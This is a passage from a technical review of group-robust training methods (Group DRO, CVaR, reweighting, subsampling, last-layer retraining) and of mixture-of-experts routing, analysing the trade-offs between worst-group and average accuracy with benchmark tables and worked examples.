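In the first column, CVaR and JTT beat average-loss training by 2.3 and 3.5 points. These small gains also depended on group labels, because the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Without those labels, CVaR, JTT and focal loss all did slightly worse than average-loss training. Loss alone was therefore not enough to identify the vulnerable groups in these data.

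The CVaR figure is in some doubt because Jeong and colleagues describe their version as acting on the losses of groups, which would mean it is not a loss-only method. However, its Waterbirds result is the same in both settings, 75.5% ± 2.2, which makes it more likely that it acted on single examples, as CVaR usually does.

Much of Group DRO's advantage over loss-only methods comes from grouping examples by class, which requires only the labels that every labelled data set already has. Its lead over average-loss training was 9.8 points with group labels and still 5.5 points with class labels alone. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, Group DRO reached 74.5% with group labels and 74.7% with class labels alone, while average-loss training scored 50.2% and 41.7%. The main problem there is a rare class, which an engineer can correct for without knowing anything about the patients.

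Choosing when to stop training matters about as much as the training objective. *Change is Hard* compared stopping rules that don't use group labels. On six data sets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the run's best. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left it only 1.8 points below. The paper's results without group labels use this second rule, so a poor stopping rule does not fully explain why the loss-only methods failed.

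A formula from Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, helps explain when mistakes do reveal a minority. Suppose a share ρ of the examples fit a shortcut, such as "water means waterbird", and the model follows the shortcut on all but a fraction ε of inputs. It then gets a fraction ε of the majority wrong and 1 − ε of the minority. The minority's share of all the mistakes is

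(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With a minority of 5% and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes, so extra weight on the mistakes goes mostly to the minority. That share falls to 32% if ε rises to 0.10, and to 33% if ε stays at 0.02 but the minority is 1% of the data. Mistakes therefore identify minority examples well when the model relies heavily on one shortcut and the minority is not too small. A group that is rare but has no shortcut against it may hardly stand out. This fits the uneven results for CVaR without group labels, which gained 6.4 points on Waterbirds but lost 18.2 on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

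### Turning mistakes into routes

Garg and colleagues use this signal to build something like a router. Their neural classification tree starts with one head per class. After a round of training, it splits each class into an easy branch, for the examples the model got right, and a hard branch, for those it got wrong. New heads then learn to predict the class and branch together, and the branches can be split again. At prediction time, the model scores every final branch and predicts the class of the highest-scoring one.

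The tree reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels. Garg and colleagues cite 90.7% and 89.3% for Group DRO, and 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. Both data sets have a strong shortcut, which suits the tree. On handwritten digits where one digit is rare, the tree scored 93.7%, no better than average-loss training at 93.9%. Group labels also contributed indirectly to the Waterbirds result, because the validation set was balanced across the groups.

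The branches collect minority examples, but with many majority examples mixed in. The hard branch for blond hair received 73% of blond men, while the easy branch kept 74% of blond women. Blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1 in the training data. If the other 26% of blond women all went to the hard branch, only about 15% of the people there would be men. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a large easy group can outnumber the minority in this way.

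They also give a theoretical argument for separate heads, which would apply to MEDRO as well. In their simplified model, each input has a core feature and a stronger spurious feature. The core feature always points to the right class, while the spurious feature points to the right class in the majority group and the wrong one in the minority. When the core feature has a strength of 1 and the spurious feature a strength of 2, a single linear classifier must have an error of at least 15.9% on one of the groups. Separate heads, each used on its own group, have an error of 1.3%.

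That comparison assumes that someone tells the model which head to use, and the advantage disappears otherwise. If both groups are equally common, the spurious feature points to the right class half the time and so gives no information about it. Every model then has an average error of at least 15.9%, and its worst-group error is at least as high as its average. Using the wrong head gives an error of 91%. In this setup, working out the group from the input is as hard as working out the class. Separate heads should therefore help most when the group is given separately at prediction time, or can be identified from the input without knowing the class.

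### Routers that see sensitive attributes

Liu and colleagues supply such facts directly by giving the router in their worst-expert method attributes such as race, sex and age. In one version the router receives only the sensitive attributes, and in another it receives all the inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on the worst demographic subgroup, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | Network without sensitive attributes | Ordinary mixture | Robust mixture, router sees only sensitive attributes | Robust mixture, router sees everything |
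|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades | 0.8300 | 0.8233 | 0.8144 | 0.8127 |
| Violent crime rates | 0.0326 | 0.0286 | 0.0287 | 0.0271 |
| Personal income | 0.0053 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 | 0.0049 |

On crime rates, the better robust mixture has 17% less error than the network without sensitive attributes, but only 5% less than the ordinary mixture. On grades, the reductions are 2.1% and 1.3%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from information about the groups rather than from the worst-case term. All the significance tests Liu and colleagues report for worst-group error compare against the network without the attributes. They also varied the weight of the worst-case term separately. Worst-group error fell as the weight rose from zero, with most of the improvement at 0.1 to 0.2.

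The router can also lower the worst-case term without improving any prediction, because an expert's loss shrinks with its routing weights. Giving two experts equal weights on every input makes each expert's loss exactly half the average loss, whereas sending every input to a single expert makes the worst expert's loss at least the full average. The term had a weight of only 5% in the main experiments, which limits the harm.

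The sensitive attributes still affect predictions through the router, although Liu and colleagues call the design fair because the experts do not receive them. If two experts predict 0.30 and 0.50, a person with routing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.32, and an otherwise identical person with the weights reversed gets 0.48. The model also needs these attributes for every new prediction, which may be unlawful or impractical in lending or hiring.

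Their second method uses a more classical procedure, expectation-maximisation, to look for hidden groups. It assumes that each group follows its own linear model, and alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting the models. It then combines the group models using one set of robust weights for everybody. In simulations with four hidden groups, this cut the worst group's error by about 11% compared with a single regression. On the three real data sets, it either gave all the groups the same model or failed to converge. The simulated data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether real populations contain such groups.

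### A separate router for each patient group

In medicine, the patient's record often includes the relevant group. *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses that group to choose the router in models that outline structures in medical images, such as skin lesions or parts of the optic nerve. Each added mixture layer has eight experts, shared by all patients, and a separate router for each value of one attribute, such as race, age band or tumour stage. The selected router picks two experts for each patch of the image. Training minimises the ordinary segmentation loss, with no adversary and no extra weight on small groups.

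The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 to 1. These are the scores for outlining the rim of the optic nerve in 2,000 eye scans.

| Method | All | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.731 | 0.811 |
| Group DRO | 0.790 | 0.747 | 0.723 | 0.808 |
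| Mixture with one router | 0.804 | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| Mixture with a router per group | 0.813 | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.825 |

Separate routers gave the best score for every group, while Group DRO slightly lowered the worst group's score. But the lowest group score had already risen from 0.731 to 0.760 with a single router, and separate routers added only another 0.009. The mixture layers roughly double the computation, from 46 to 90 billion operations per image, so part of the improvement may come from using a larger model. The extra routers add almost no computation.

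On skin lesions, with age as the attribute, separate routers made practically no difference. The overall score rose from 0.882 to 0.884, and the lowest score for any age group stayed at 0.864. Oh and colleagues give no error bars, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

The third task was to outline the area for radiotherapy in 132 prostate cancer patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The overall score rose from 0.687 with one router to 0.711 with a router for each tumour stage. For the 12 patients with the most advanced stage, the score rose from 0.682 to 0.767. But the study's own equity score, which divides the overall score by one plus the sum of the groups' distances from it, fell from 0.584 to 0.546.

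The fall in the equity score comes from a single patient, the only one in the test set with a stage 1 tumour. The model did unusually well on that scan, scoring 0.828, and this raises the measured inequality between groups. Without that group, the equity score is about 0.60 for both mixtures. The separate routers thus improved the overall result here without making the groups more equal.

### Group weights in a small mixture

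*Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (Hwang, 2026) uses the group labels only during training. The model has four experts on a ResNet-18, uses soft routing, and predicts whether annotators marked a CelebA face as attractive. Each example's weight is inversely proportional to the number of training examples with the same label and sex. A second term in the training objective favors spreading the routing weights over the experts.

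| Training | Fairness gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 13.3 | 81.0% |
| Group weights | 4.2 | 79.6% |
| Group weights and router term | 4.1 | 80.0% |

The fairness gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, averaged over the two labels. Fixed group weights reduced it by more than two thirds, and the router term changed it by only 0.1 points. Hwang reports no repeated runs, so both the 0.1-point change and the 0.4-point recovery in accuracy could be noise.

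Accuracy barely affected which models Hwang selected. The selection score, the fairness gap plus half the error rate, was meant to weight fairness and accuracy equally. But the published scores express the gap in percentage points and the error rate as a fraction, so an extra 20 percentage points of error adds only 0.1 to the score, the same as an extra 0.1 percentage points in the gap.

The results also do not show that the experts made the weighting more effective. The network without experts had a gap of 27.8 points between men and women, about twice that of the ordinary mixture, but a smaller gap between age groups, 16.8 points against 22.4. Hwang did not train that network with the same group weights, which would have shown whether the mixture was needed.

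## What does robustness cost in average accuracy?

Training for the worst case usually lowers average accuracy. In the fullest comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, while raising worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points respectively. A robust model can lose average accuracy because no single rule works well for every group, because training gives weight to examples that no model could get right, or because unequal weights reduce the effective number of examples. When a network fits its training data perfectly, the weights may have no effect.

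### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a medical test gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In group A, which makes up 90% of patients, everyone with a score above 0.4 is ill. In group B, the other 10%, everyone above 0.6 is ill. If a model uses only the score and applies one threshold t between 0.4 and 0.6, it misclassifies a share t − 0.4 of group A and 0.6 − t of group B.

| Threshold | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Average accuracy |
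|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Average-loss training would choose 0.40 and worst-case training 0.50. Group A loses a point of accuracy for every point that group B gains, so the average falls by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. If the minority's share is α, average accuracy falls by 1 − 2α points for each point gained in worst-group accuracy, which is close to one point when the minority is very small.

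Improving the worst group lowers average accuracy far less on the benchmarks than in the example. On CelebA, Group DRO lost about 0.05 points of average accuracy for each point it gained on the worst group, which has under 1% of the data. The groups in CelebA conflict much less than those in the example, because a rule based on hair colour works for both men and women, and average-loss training had just learned a worse rule.

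Average accuracy falls further as training puts more emphasis on robustness. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss before the adversary compares the losses, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This favours small groups, which the model tends to overfit. With C = 2, the smallest Waterbirds group, with 56 images, gets an extra 0.27 and the largest, with 3,498, gets 0.03. Without this adjustment, a strongly regularised Group DRO model had a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% and an average accuracy of 96.6%, only 0.7 points below ordinary training. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, or about half a point for each point gained.

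### Weight on unanswerable examples

Extra weight helps only if the model can still learn something from the example. Suppose 90% of examples have a loss of 0.1, and the labels of the other 10% are coin flips. The best prediction for those labels is 50%, with a loss of 0.69. An exponential tilt with η = 2 gives these examples 27% of the weight, and CVaR over the worst tenth gives them all of it. Once the model predicts 50% for them, their gradients average to zero, so the extra weight adds noise and leaves less weight for the examples that the model could improve on.

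Group DRO can waste weight on a group whose loss cannot be reduced further. Suppose no model can get the loss on group B below 0.6, while group A could reach 0.1. The worst-group loss is then 0.6 whether group A's loss is 0.1 or 0.5, so lowering group A's loss from 0.5 to 0.1 does not improve the objective. At a loss of 0.6, the model gives a typical correct label a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.90 at a loss of 0.1. Discarding suspected outliers reduces this waste but risks discarding a minority as well.

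### Fewer effective examples

Unequal weights also make every estimate noisier. If each example's gradient contains independent noise with variance σ², a weighted average with weights q_i that sum to one has variance σ² Σ_i q_i². An equally weighted average of m examples has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = 1 / Σ_i q_i².

Equal weights give n_eff = n, and CVaR with a cap of Γ/n gives n_eff = n/Γ when n/Γ is a whole number. On the earlier four-example batch, a tilt with η = 2 reduces n_eff from 4 to 1.2.

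Waterbirds has four groups, with 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. If every group gets a quarter of the weight, an image in group g has a weight of 1/(4n_g), and

Σ_i q_i² = (1/16)(1/3498 + 1/1057 + 1/184 + 1/56) = 0.00153.

The effective sample size is therefore about 652, out of 4,795 images, which makes the standard error of an average over the data 2.7 times as large as with equal weights. By the same calculation, the effective sample size is about 12% of the examples on CelebA and 13% on MultiNLI.

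The tilt in Robust MoE is milder. Its weights had a perplexity of 73% of the batch size. The effective sample size cannot exceed the perplexity, so the weights raise the standard error by at least 17%. The true increase may be larger, because this estimate assumes that every example is equally noisy, whereas examples with high losses often have larger and more variable gradients.

Giving a small group more weight also adds no information about it, because the model still has only the same 56 images of that group to learn from. In the strongly regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

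### When reweighting does nothing

If a network fits every training example with zero loss, its weighted loss is zero under any weights, so it is optimal for average-loss training, Group DRO and CVaR, however badly it does on new examples from a small group. Large networks often come close to this. Under standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' models classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group.

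They then prevented the perfect fit in two ways. The first was to raise the coefficient of the ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives average test accuracy, followed by worst-group test accuracy.

| Data set | Regularisation | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
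|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7%, 21.3% | 96.6%, 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8%, 37.8% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
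| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, Group DRO barely changed worst-group or average accuracy under standard settings. It raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy once the model could no longer fit all the training data. Under average-loss training, regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy on the two image data sets, because the rare examples were the first the model failed to fit. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

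The Waterbirds result under standard settings doesn't fit the argument well. Both models fitted the training data perfectly, but Group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group. The group weights evidently influenced which of the many perfect fits the network reached, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that under certain conditions the weights have no such influence. Their result covers any method that repeatedly reweights the examples and trains on the weighted loss. In the simplest case, a linear model with squared error, each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change only the multiples, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus some combination of the inputs. If the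 inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label, so every weighting that drives the training loss to zero produces the same final parameters.

For example, suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with labels 1 and −1, and all three parameters start at zero. The third parameter never changes, and training ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the second example has 1% of the weight or 99%. The weights on the examples affect only how quickly the model fits each label.

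Zhai and colleagues extend this to neural networks under stronger assumptions. The network must be fully connected and extremely wide, start from a particular kind of random initialisation, and train indefinitely with a small learning rate on squared error. Each example's weight must also settle at a positive value. For classification with the logistic loss, they prove a similar result for linear models, which all converge to the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. An ℓ2 penalty changes the outcome only if it noticeably worsens the fit. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of average-loss training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In an illustration with a linear model and six images of digits, average-loss training, fixed group weights and Group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a weak one, but not with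 a strong one.

Several cases fall outside the assumptions. Real networks have finite width, and their internal features change during training, while those of extremely wide networks barely change. Engineers also stop training at some point. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits but cite studies in which reweighting still rarely beat average-loss training on real applications, even with early stopping. Removing an example also falls outside the assumptions, because its weight is then zero.

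### Balancing the data

Group balancing by subsampling keeps every example from the smallest group and a random set of the same size from each of the others, then trains on the average loss. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and about 3% of the data on CelebA.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with Group DRO and with fixed weights that make the groups equally likely in each batch. They tried 50 random settings for each method and ran each setting five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

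| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Equal group weights | 84.3% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Without MultiNLI, the three methods that use group labels average 81.3%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so the adversary adds nothing over simple balancing. On MultiNLI, Group DRO leads by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI, where a negation word signals contradiction, applies to few examples. The model therefore needs many other features, and balancing loses too much of the data needed to learn them. Equal group weights leave about the same effective share of the data on MultiNLI as on the image data sets, so the harm from a smaller effective sample must depend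 on how much data the task requires.

Only subsampling worked well without regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues excluded early stopping and strong penalties, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with subsampling, 10.3 with Group DRO and 12.0 with equal group weights. The theory of Zhai and colleagues would suggest this pattern, though the networks do not meet its assumptions. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation by proving that, for maximum-margin classifiers, discarding data to balance the groups can lower worst-group error when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

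The table also shows that Group DRO's advantage depends on the baseline. On CelebA, average-loss training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, but 47.8% in the fullest comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, so Group DRO's advantage shrank from 41 points to 7. Idrissi and colleagues do not report average accuracy in this comparison, so their better baseline may also have lost some average accuracy.

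### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take a network trained to minimize average loss and replace only its final layer. They fit the new layer, a logistic regression, to a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

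The method assumes that the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 38% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network therefore already had features for recognising birds, although pretraining on ImageNet probably supplied many of them.

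The next table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. The Group DRO figures come from earlier work.

| Data set | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 98.1% | 91.4%, 93.5% | 92.9%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9%, 95.3% | 88.9%, 92.9% | 88.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9%, 82.8% | 77.7%, 81.4% | 74.7%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6%, 92.1% | 69.9%, 88.9% | 70.1%, 87.2% |

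Retraining the last layer matched Group DRO on three of the four data sets. It reduced average accuracy by a mean of 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for Group DRO, but it takes less compute and needs group labels only for the validation data.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

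Delzer and Bender tested it under much harsher conditions in their reproducibility study. In most of their data sets, each minority group had only eight of the 800 training images and two validation images. Mean accuracy across groups, averaged over nine test cases, was 64.7% before correction, 68.8% after last-layer retraining and 71.3% after Group DRO.

The zero-loss problem explains part of this. To treat all methods equally, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, against Kirichenko and colleagues' advice. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so almost no loss remained to learn from. They applied Group DRO to the same trained networks, and it probably had the same problem. Last-layer retraining did much better on a set of ovarian follicle images, gaining 10 points. Each group there had 93 images for retraining,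 and the network still got 18% of them wrong.

The best method in their study reached 84.1% by adding images instead of reweighting existing ones. It generates altered versions of the training images, labels them with a teacher, and adds those on which the network's prediction changed but the correct label did not. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so this method used information that the others lacked. Even so, the result fits the argument that reweighting a few examples cannot add information missing from them.

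Giving up average accuracy also protects a model only against the shifts that the groups describe. Jo and colleagues trained models on CelebA with blond men who wore no glasses and tested them with blond men who did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy stayed at about 92%. Their method, which also allows for changes within groups, reached 72.1% worst-group accuracy and 91.3% average accuracy.

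### Language models that never reach zero loss

The zero-loss argument does not apply to a large MoE language model that trains for one pass over its data. Each batch is new, so the model cannot have memorised it, and much text is unpredictable even in principle. In the smaller DRMoET models, even the best expert had a loss above 2. Example weights can therefore change the final model without any special regularisation, but all three ways that robustness lowers average accuracy apply in full. The zero-loss argument can apply to fine-tuning, where several passes over a small data set can bring the loss close to zero.

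High loss is an ambiguous signal here too. *ToReMi* (2025) notes that researchers use it to identify both challenging and noisy samples. Pretraining results are also mixed. According to *DataFlex* (2026), Sow and colleagues gave higher-loss samples larger weights and reported faster convergence and better overall performance. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues got large gains by giving higher-loss domains smaller weights.

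Li and colleagues' method, LARE, weights each domain in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss, on the reasoning that a domain with a higher loss also has noisier gradients. In a simple model of classification with mislabelled examples, they prove that the typical size of this noise grows with the square root of the loss. The weighting stops the noisiest domain from dominating the updates.

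They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. LARE ended with 2.4 times as much weight on mathematics as on knowledge, which implies that the loss on knowledge was nearly six times the loss on mathematics. A tilt across these domains would have moved weight towards knowledge instead. With 30 billion training tokens, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 31.4% to 32.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In a longer run that included computer code, scores on all five benchmarks improved, by an average of 7.8 points.

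This result is only indirect evidence about worst-case training. In their sweep of fixed weights, Li and colleagues weighted mathematics one to seven times as heavily as knowledge, so they never gave knowledge, the high-loss domain, extra weight. Most results come from single runs, and they measure benchmark scores rather than the loss on the worst domain. Sow and colleagues weighted individual samples, which may behave differently from domains. Still, the result shows that high loss alone is not enough reason to give a domain more weight. The reducible loss described earlier may be a better signal.

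These were dense models, and the same weights might work differently in an MoE, where they would also affect the router. Cao and colleagues tried a regularised Group DRO update in continued pretraining of a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model, but they describe the test as preliminary. They report average task accuracy, which doesn't show how well the model did on the weakest domain.

### Do extra experts soften the trade-off?

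In the two-group example, a mixture of experts can avoid the trade-off by using one expert with a threshold of 0.4 and another with a threshold of 0.6. If the router sends every patient to the right expert for their group, both groups reach 100% accuracy. If it sends only a fraction c of each group to the right expert, regardless of score, both groups have an error of 0.2(1 − c). With c = 0.5 the error is 10%, no better than with the single threshold of 0.5. With c = 0.9 it is 2%, so the mixture matches the average accuracy of the best single threshold and raises group B's accuracy from 80% to 98%.

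Matching that average gets harder as the minority shrinks. The best single threshold has an average error of 0.2α, so this router does better only if it is right more than a fraction 1 − α of the time. If the minority is 1% of the data, the router must be right more than 99% of the time.

Adding experts can also hurt performance. An expert that serves only a small group has few examples to learn from. A larger model can also memorise its training set more easily, after which reweighting the examples no longer matters.

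The mixture studies do not settle how much average accuracy robust training loses. Compared with average-loss mixtures of the same design, Robust MoE lost 1.6 points on CIFAR-10H and gained 0.2 on CivilComments, while DRMoET gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on language benchmarks. Because the design was the same in each comparison, these results don't show how the number of experts affects accuracy. MEDRO had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on CelebA and Waterbirds, but its average accuracy was 1.5 and 1.9 points lower, respectively. A single classifier trained with more weight on the worst group might also have gained worst-group accuracy and lost average accuracy.

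A proper test would compare a mixture with a single network given the same training compute, data and number of tuning runs. Researchers would train each at several strengths of reweighting, including none, repeat every run with different random seeds, and plot average accuracy against worst-group accuracy. Experts reduce the trade-off only if the mixture gives up less average accuracy for the same gain in worst-group accuracy. If the mixture is better by the same margin at every strength, it is a better model but does not reduce the trade-off. A third set of runs, using a mixture with an untrained router that assigns inputs at random, would show whether any reduction comes from learned routing or only from the additional parameters.

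## When the router is at fault, is reweighting the right remedy?

Giving hard examples more weight can teach the experts more about them, but it is an indirect way to correct a router that picks the wrong experts. In a top-k language model, training never runs the experts that the router leaves out, so reweighting an example cannot show that one of them would have done better. Methods that change the routing itself have improved accuracy by at most about a point on most ordinary benchmarks and by more on some shifted data. It is still unclear how much error bad routing causes.

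### How often does a better route exist?

When Teng and colleagues forced tokens onto middle-ranked experts, the loss more than doubled. That demonstrates how much damage bad routing can do, but not how often ordinary routing is bad. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, addressed the second question in four trained language models. Their main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each MoE layer and uses 8 per token. The model solved competition mathematics problems, and they kept one correct solution for each of 100 problems. For every token in a solution, they then did the following at the final MoE layer:

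1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the top 8. Repeat this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes.
3. Run the rest of the model with each route, and record the probability it gives to the token that came next in the solution.

All the routes use the same number of experts, so they need the same compute. Yoon and colleagues sorted the tokens into three groups by their mean probability under the alternative routes: confident (above 0.9), ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) and fragile (0.5 or less).

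| Tokens | Share | Router's route is the best of 33 | Probability, router's route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The route hardly matters on confident tokens, but on fragile tokens the best route raised the probability by 20.4 points. The gap was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8 points). In the final layers of the other three models, it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

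These gaps overstate the router's mistakes because the experimenters pick the best route after seeing the next token. If the routes differed only by luck, with probabilities normally distributed around 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would average about 61%, almost exactly the observed figure. The router's route was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of fragile tokens, compared with 3% for a random pick, but it was in the top ten on 36.7%, compared with 30% for a random pick. This is roughly what we would expect if the other 32 routes were random variations centred on the router's.

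Some fragile tokens also have several good continuations, and favouring the one that happened to appear does not make a route better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement in such cases. The study establishes that the choice of experts matters on hard tokens, and that the router's choice there is about as good as a typical noisy variation on it. It does not establish whether any router could have identified better experts in advance.

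### Why extra weight does not reach unused experts

The gradient explains why training might leave such routing errors in place. In the earlier notation, an MoE layer has the output o(x) = Σ F_i(x) FFN_i(x), summed over the chosen experts. The derivative of the loss L with respect to the router's score for a chosen expert j is

F_j(x) · ∇L · (FFN_j(x) − o(x)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For every other expert the derivative is zero. Yoon and colleagues call this the counterfactual blind spot. If an example has weight q, each derivative is multiplied by q, and zero stays zero. Load balancing can bring neglected experts into use, but it responds to overall traffic and carries no information about which expert would have helped a particular token.

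Extra weight can still help indirectly. The derivatives over the chosen experts' scores sum to zero, so a training step raises some scores and lowers others. An expert that does badly on a token may eventually drop out of the top k. The next expert in the ranking then takes its place, whether or not it is better.

Soft routing avoids this problem because every expert runs on every input, and an example's weight affects the router's scores for all of them. Reweighting is therefore a more direct remedy for bad routing in a small soft mixture than in a large language model.

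### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether a router can learn to find the better routes. They retrained only the final router, about 0.001% of the parameters, on roughly 2,200 correct solutions per model. For each token with a loss above 0.1, they sampled alternative routes and kept the one with the lowest loss. If its loss was lower than the current route's, the update raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered the scores of those found only in the current one. The weight of each update was the difference in loss between the two routes.

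Yoon and colleagues tested two retrained models on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts per problem, and measured the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of K. The researchers present this as a check that some improvement is possible, not as a practical way to improve routing. Their confidence bands account for random variation between attempts, but not for the choice of problems or variation between training runs.

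Their breakdown by token suggests that the new router found few of the better routes. On solutions written by the original Qwen model, the share of fragile tokens for which the router chose the best route rose from 0.6% to 1.9%, but the mean probability on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Their figures imply that the mean probability over all tokens rose from about 89.6% to 89.8%. Choosing the best sampled route in hindsight would have raised it to 93.6%, so the update achieved at most about a twentieth of the apparent gain. Retraining more routers on more data might achieve more, but much of the gain may be luck that no router could predict.

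### What correct routing can do that weights cannot

In principle, correct routing can help a rare group more than any reweighting. In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) analyse a linear model in which each input belongs to one of several kinds. Only the features for that kind carry a signal, but all features contain noise. They compare one dense regression on all the features with a mixture that has one regression per kind, the same total number of coefficients, and a router that is always right. They prove that the mixture's expected error is never higher than the dense regression's.

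In a simple example, there are two kinds of input, each with its own relevant feature. The outcome equals the signal in the relevant feature, which has variance 1, and every feature also contains noise with variance 0.25. Each expert's best coefficient is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which gives a mean squared error of 0.20. The dense model's best coefficient for kind i is p_i/(p_i + 0.25), where p_i is the share of that kind in training. If one kind makes up 5% of the data, its coefficient is only 0.17, because its feature contains only noise in the other 95%. These formulas give the following errors.

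| Model | Rare kind | Common kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, average loss | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Dense, equal group weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mixture with a perfect router | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Equal group weights are also the Group DRO solution here. They help the rare kind a great deal but harm the common one. Correct routing gives both kinds a lower error than any weighting does. A real dense network is not linear and could learn to ignore irrelevant features, so the difference should be smaller in practice.

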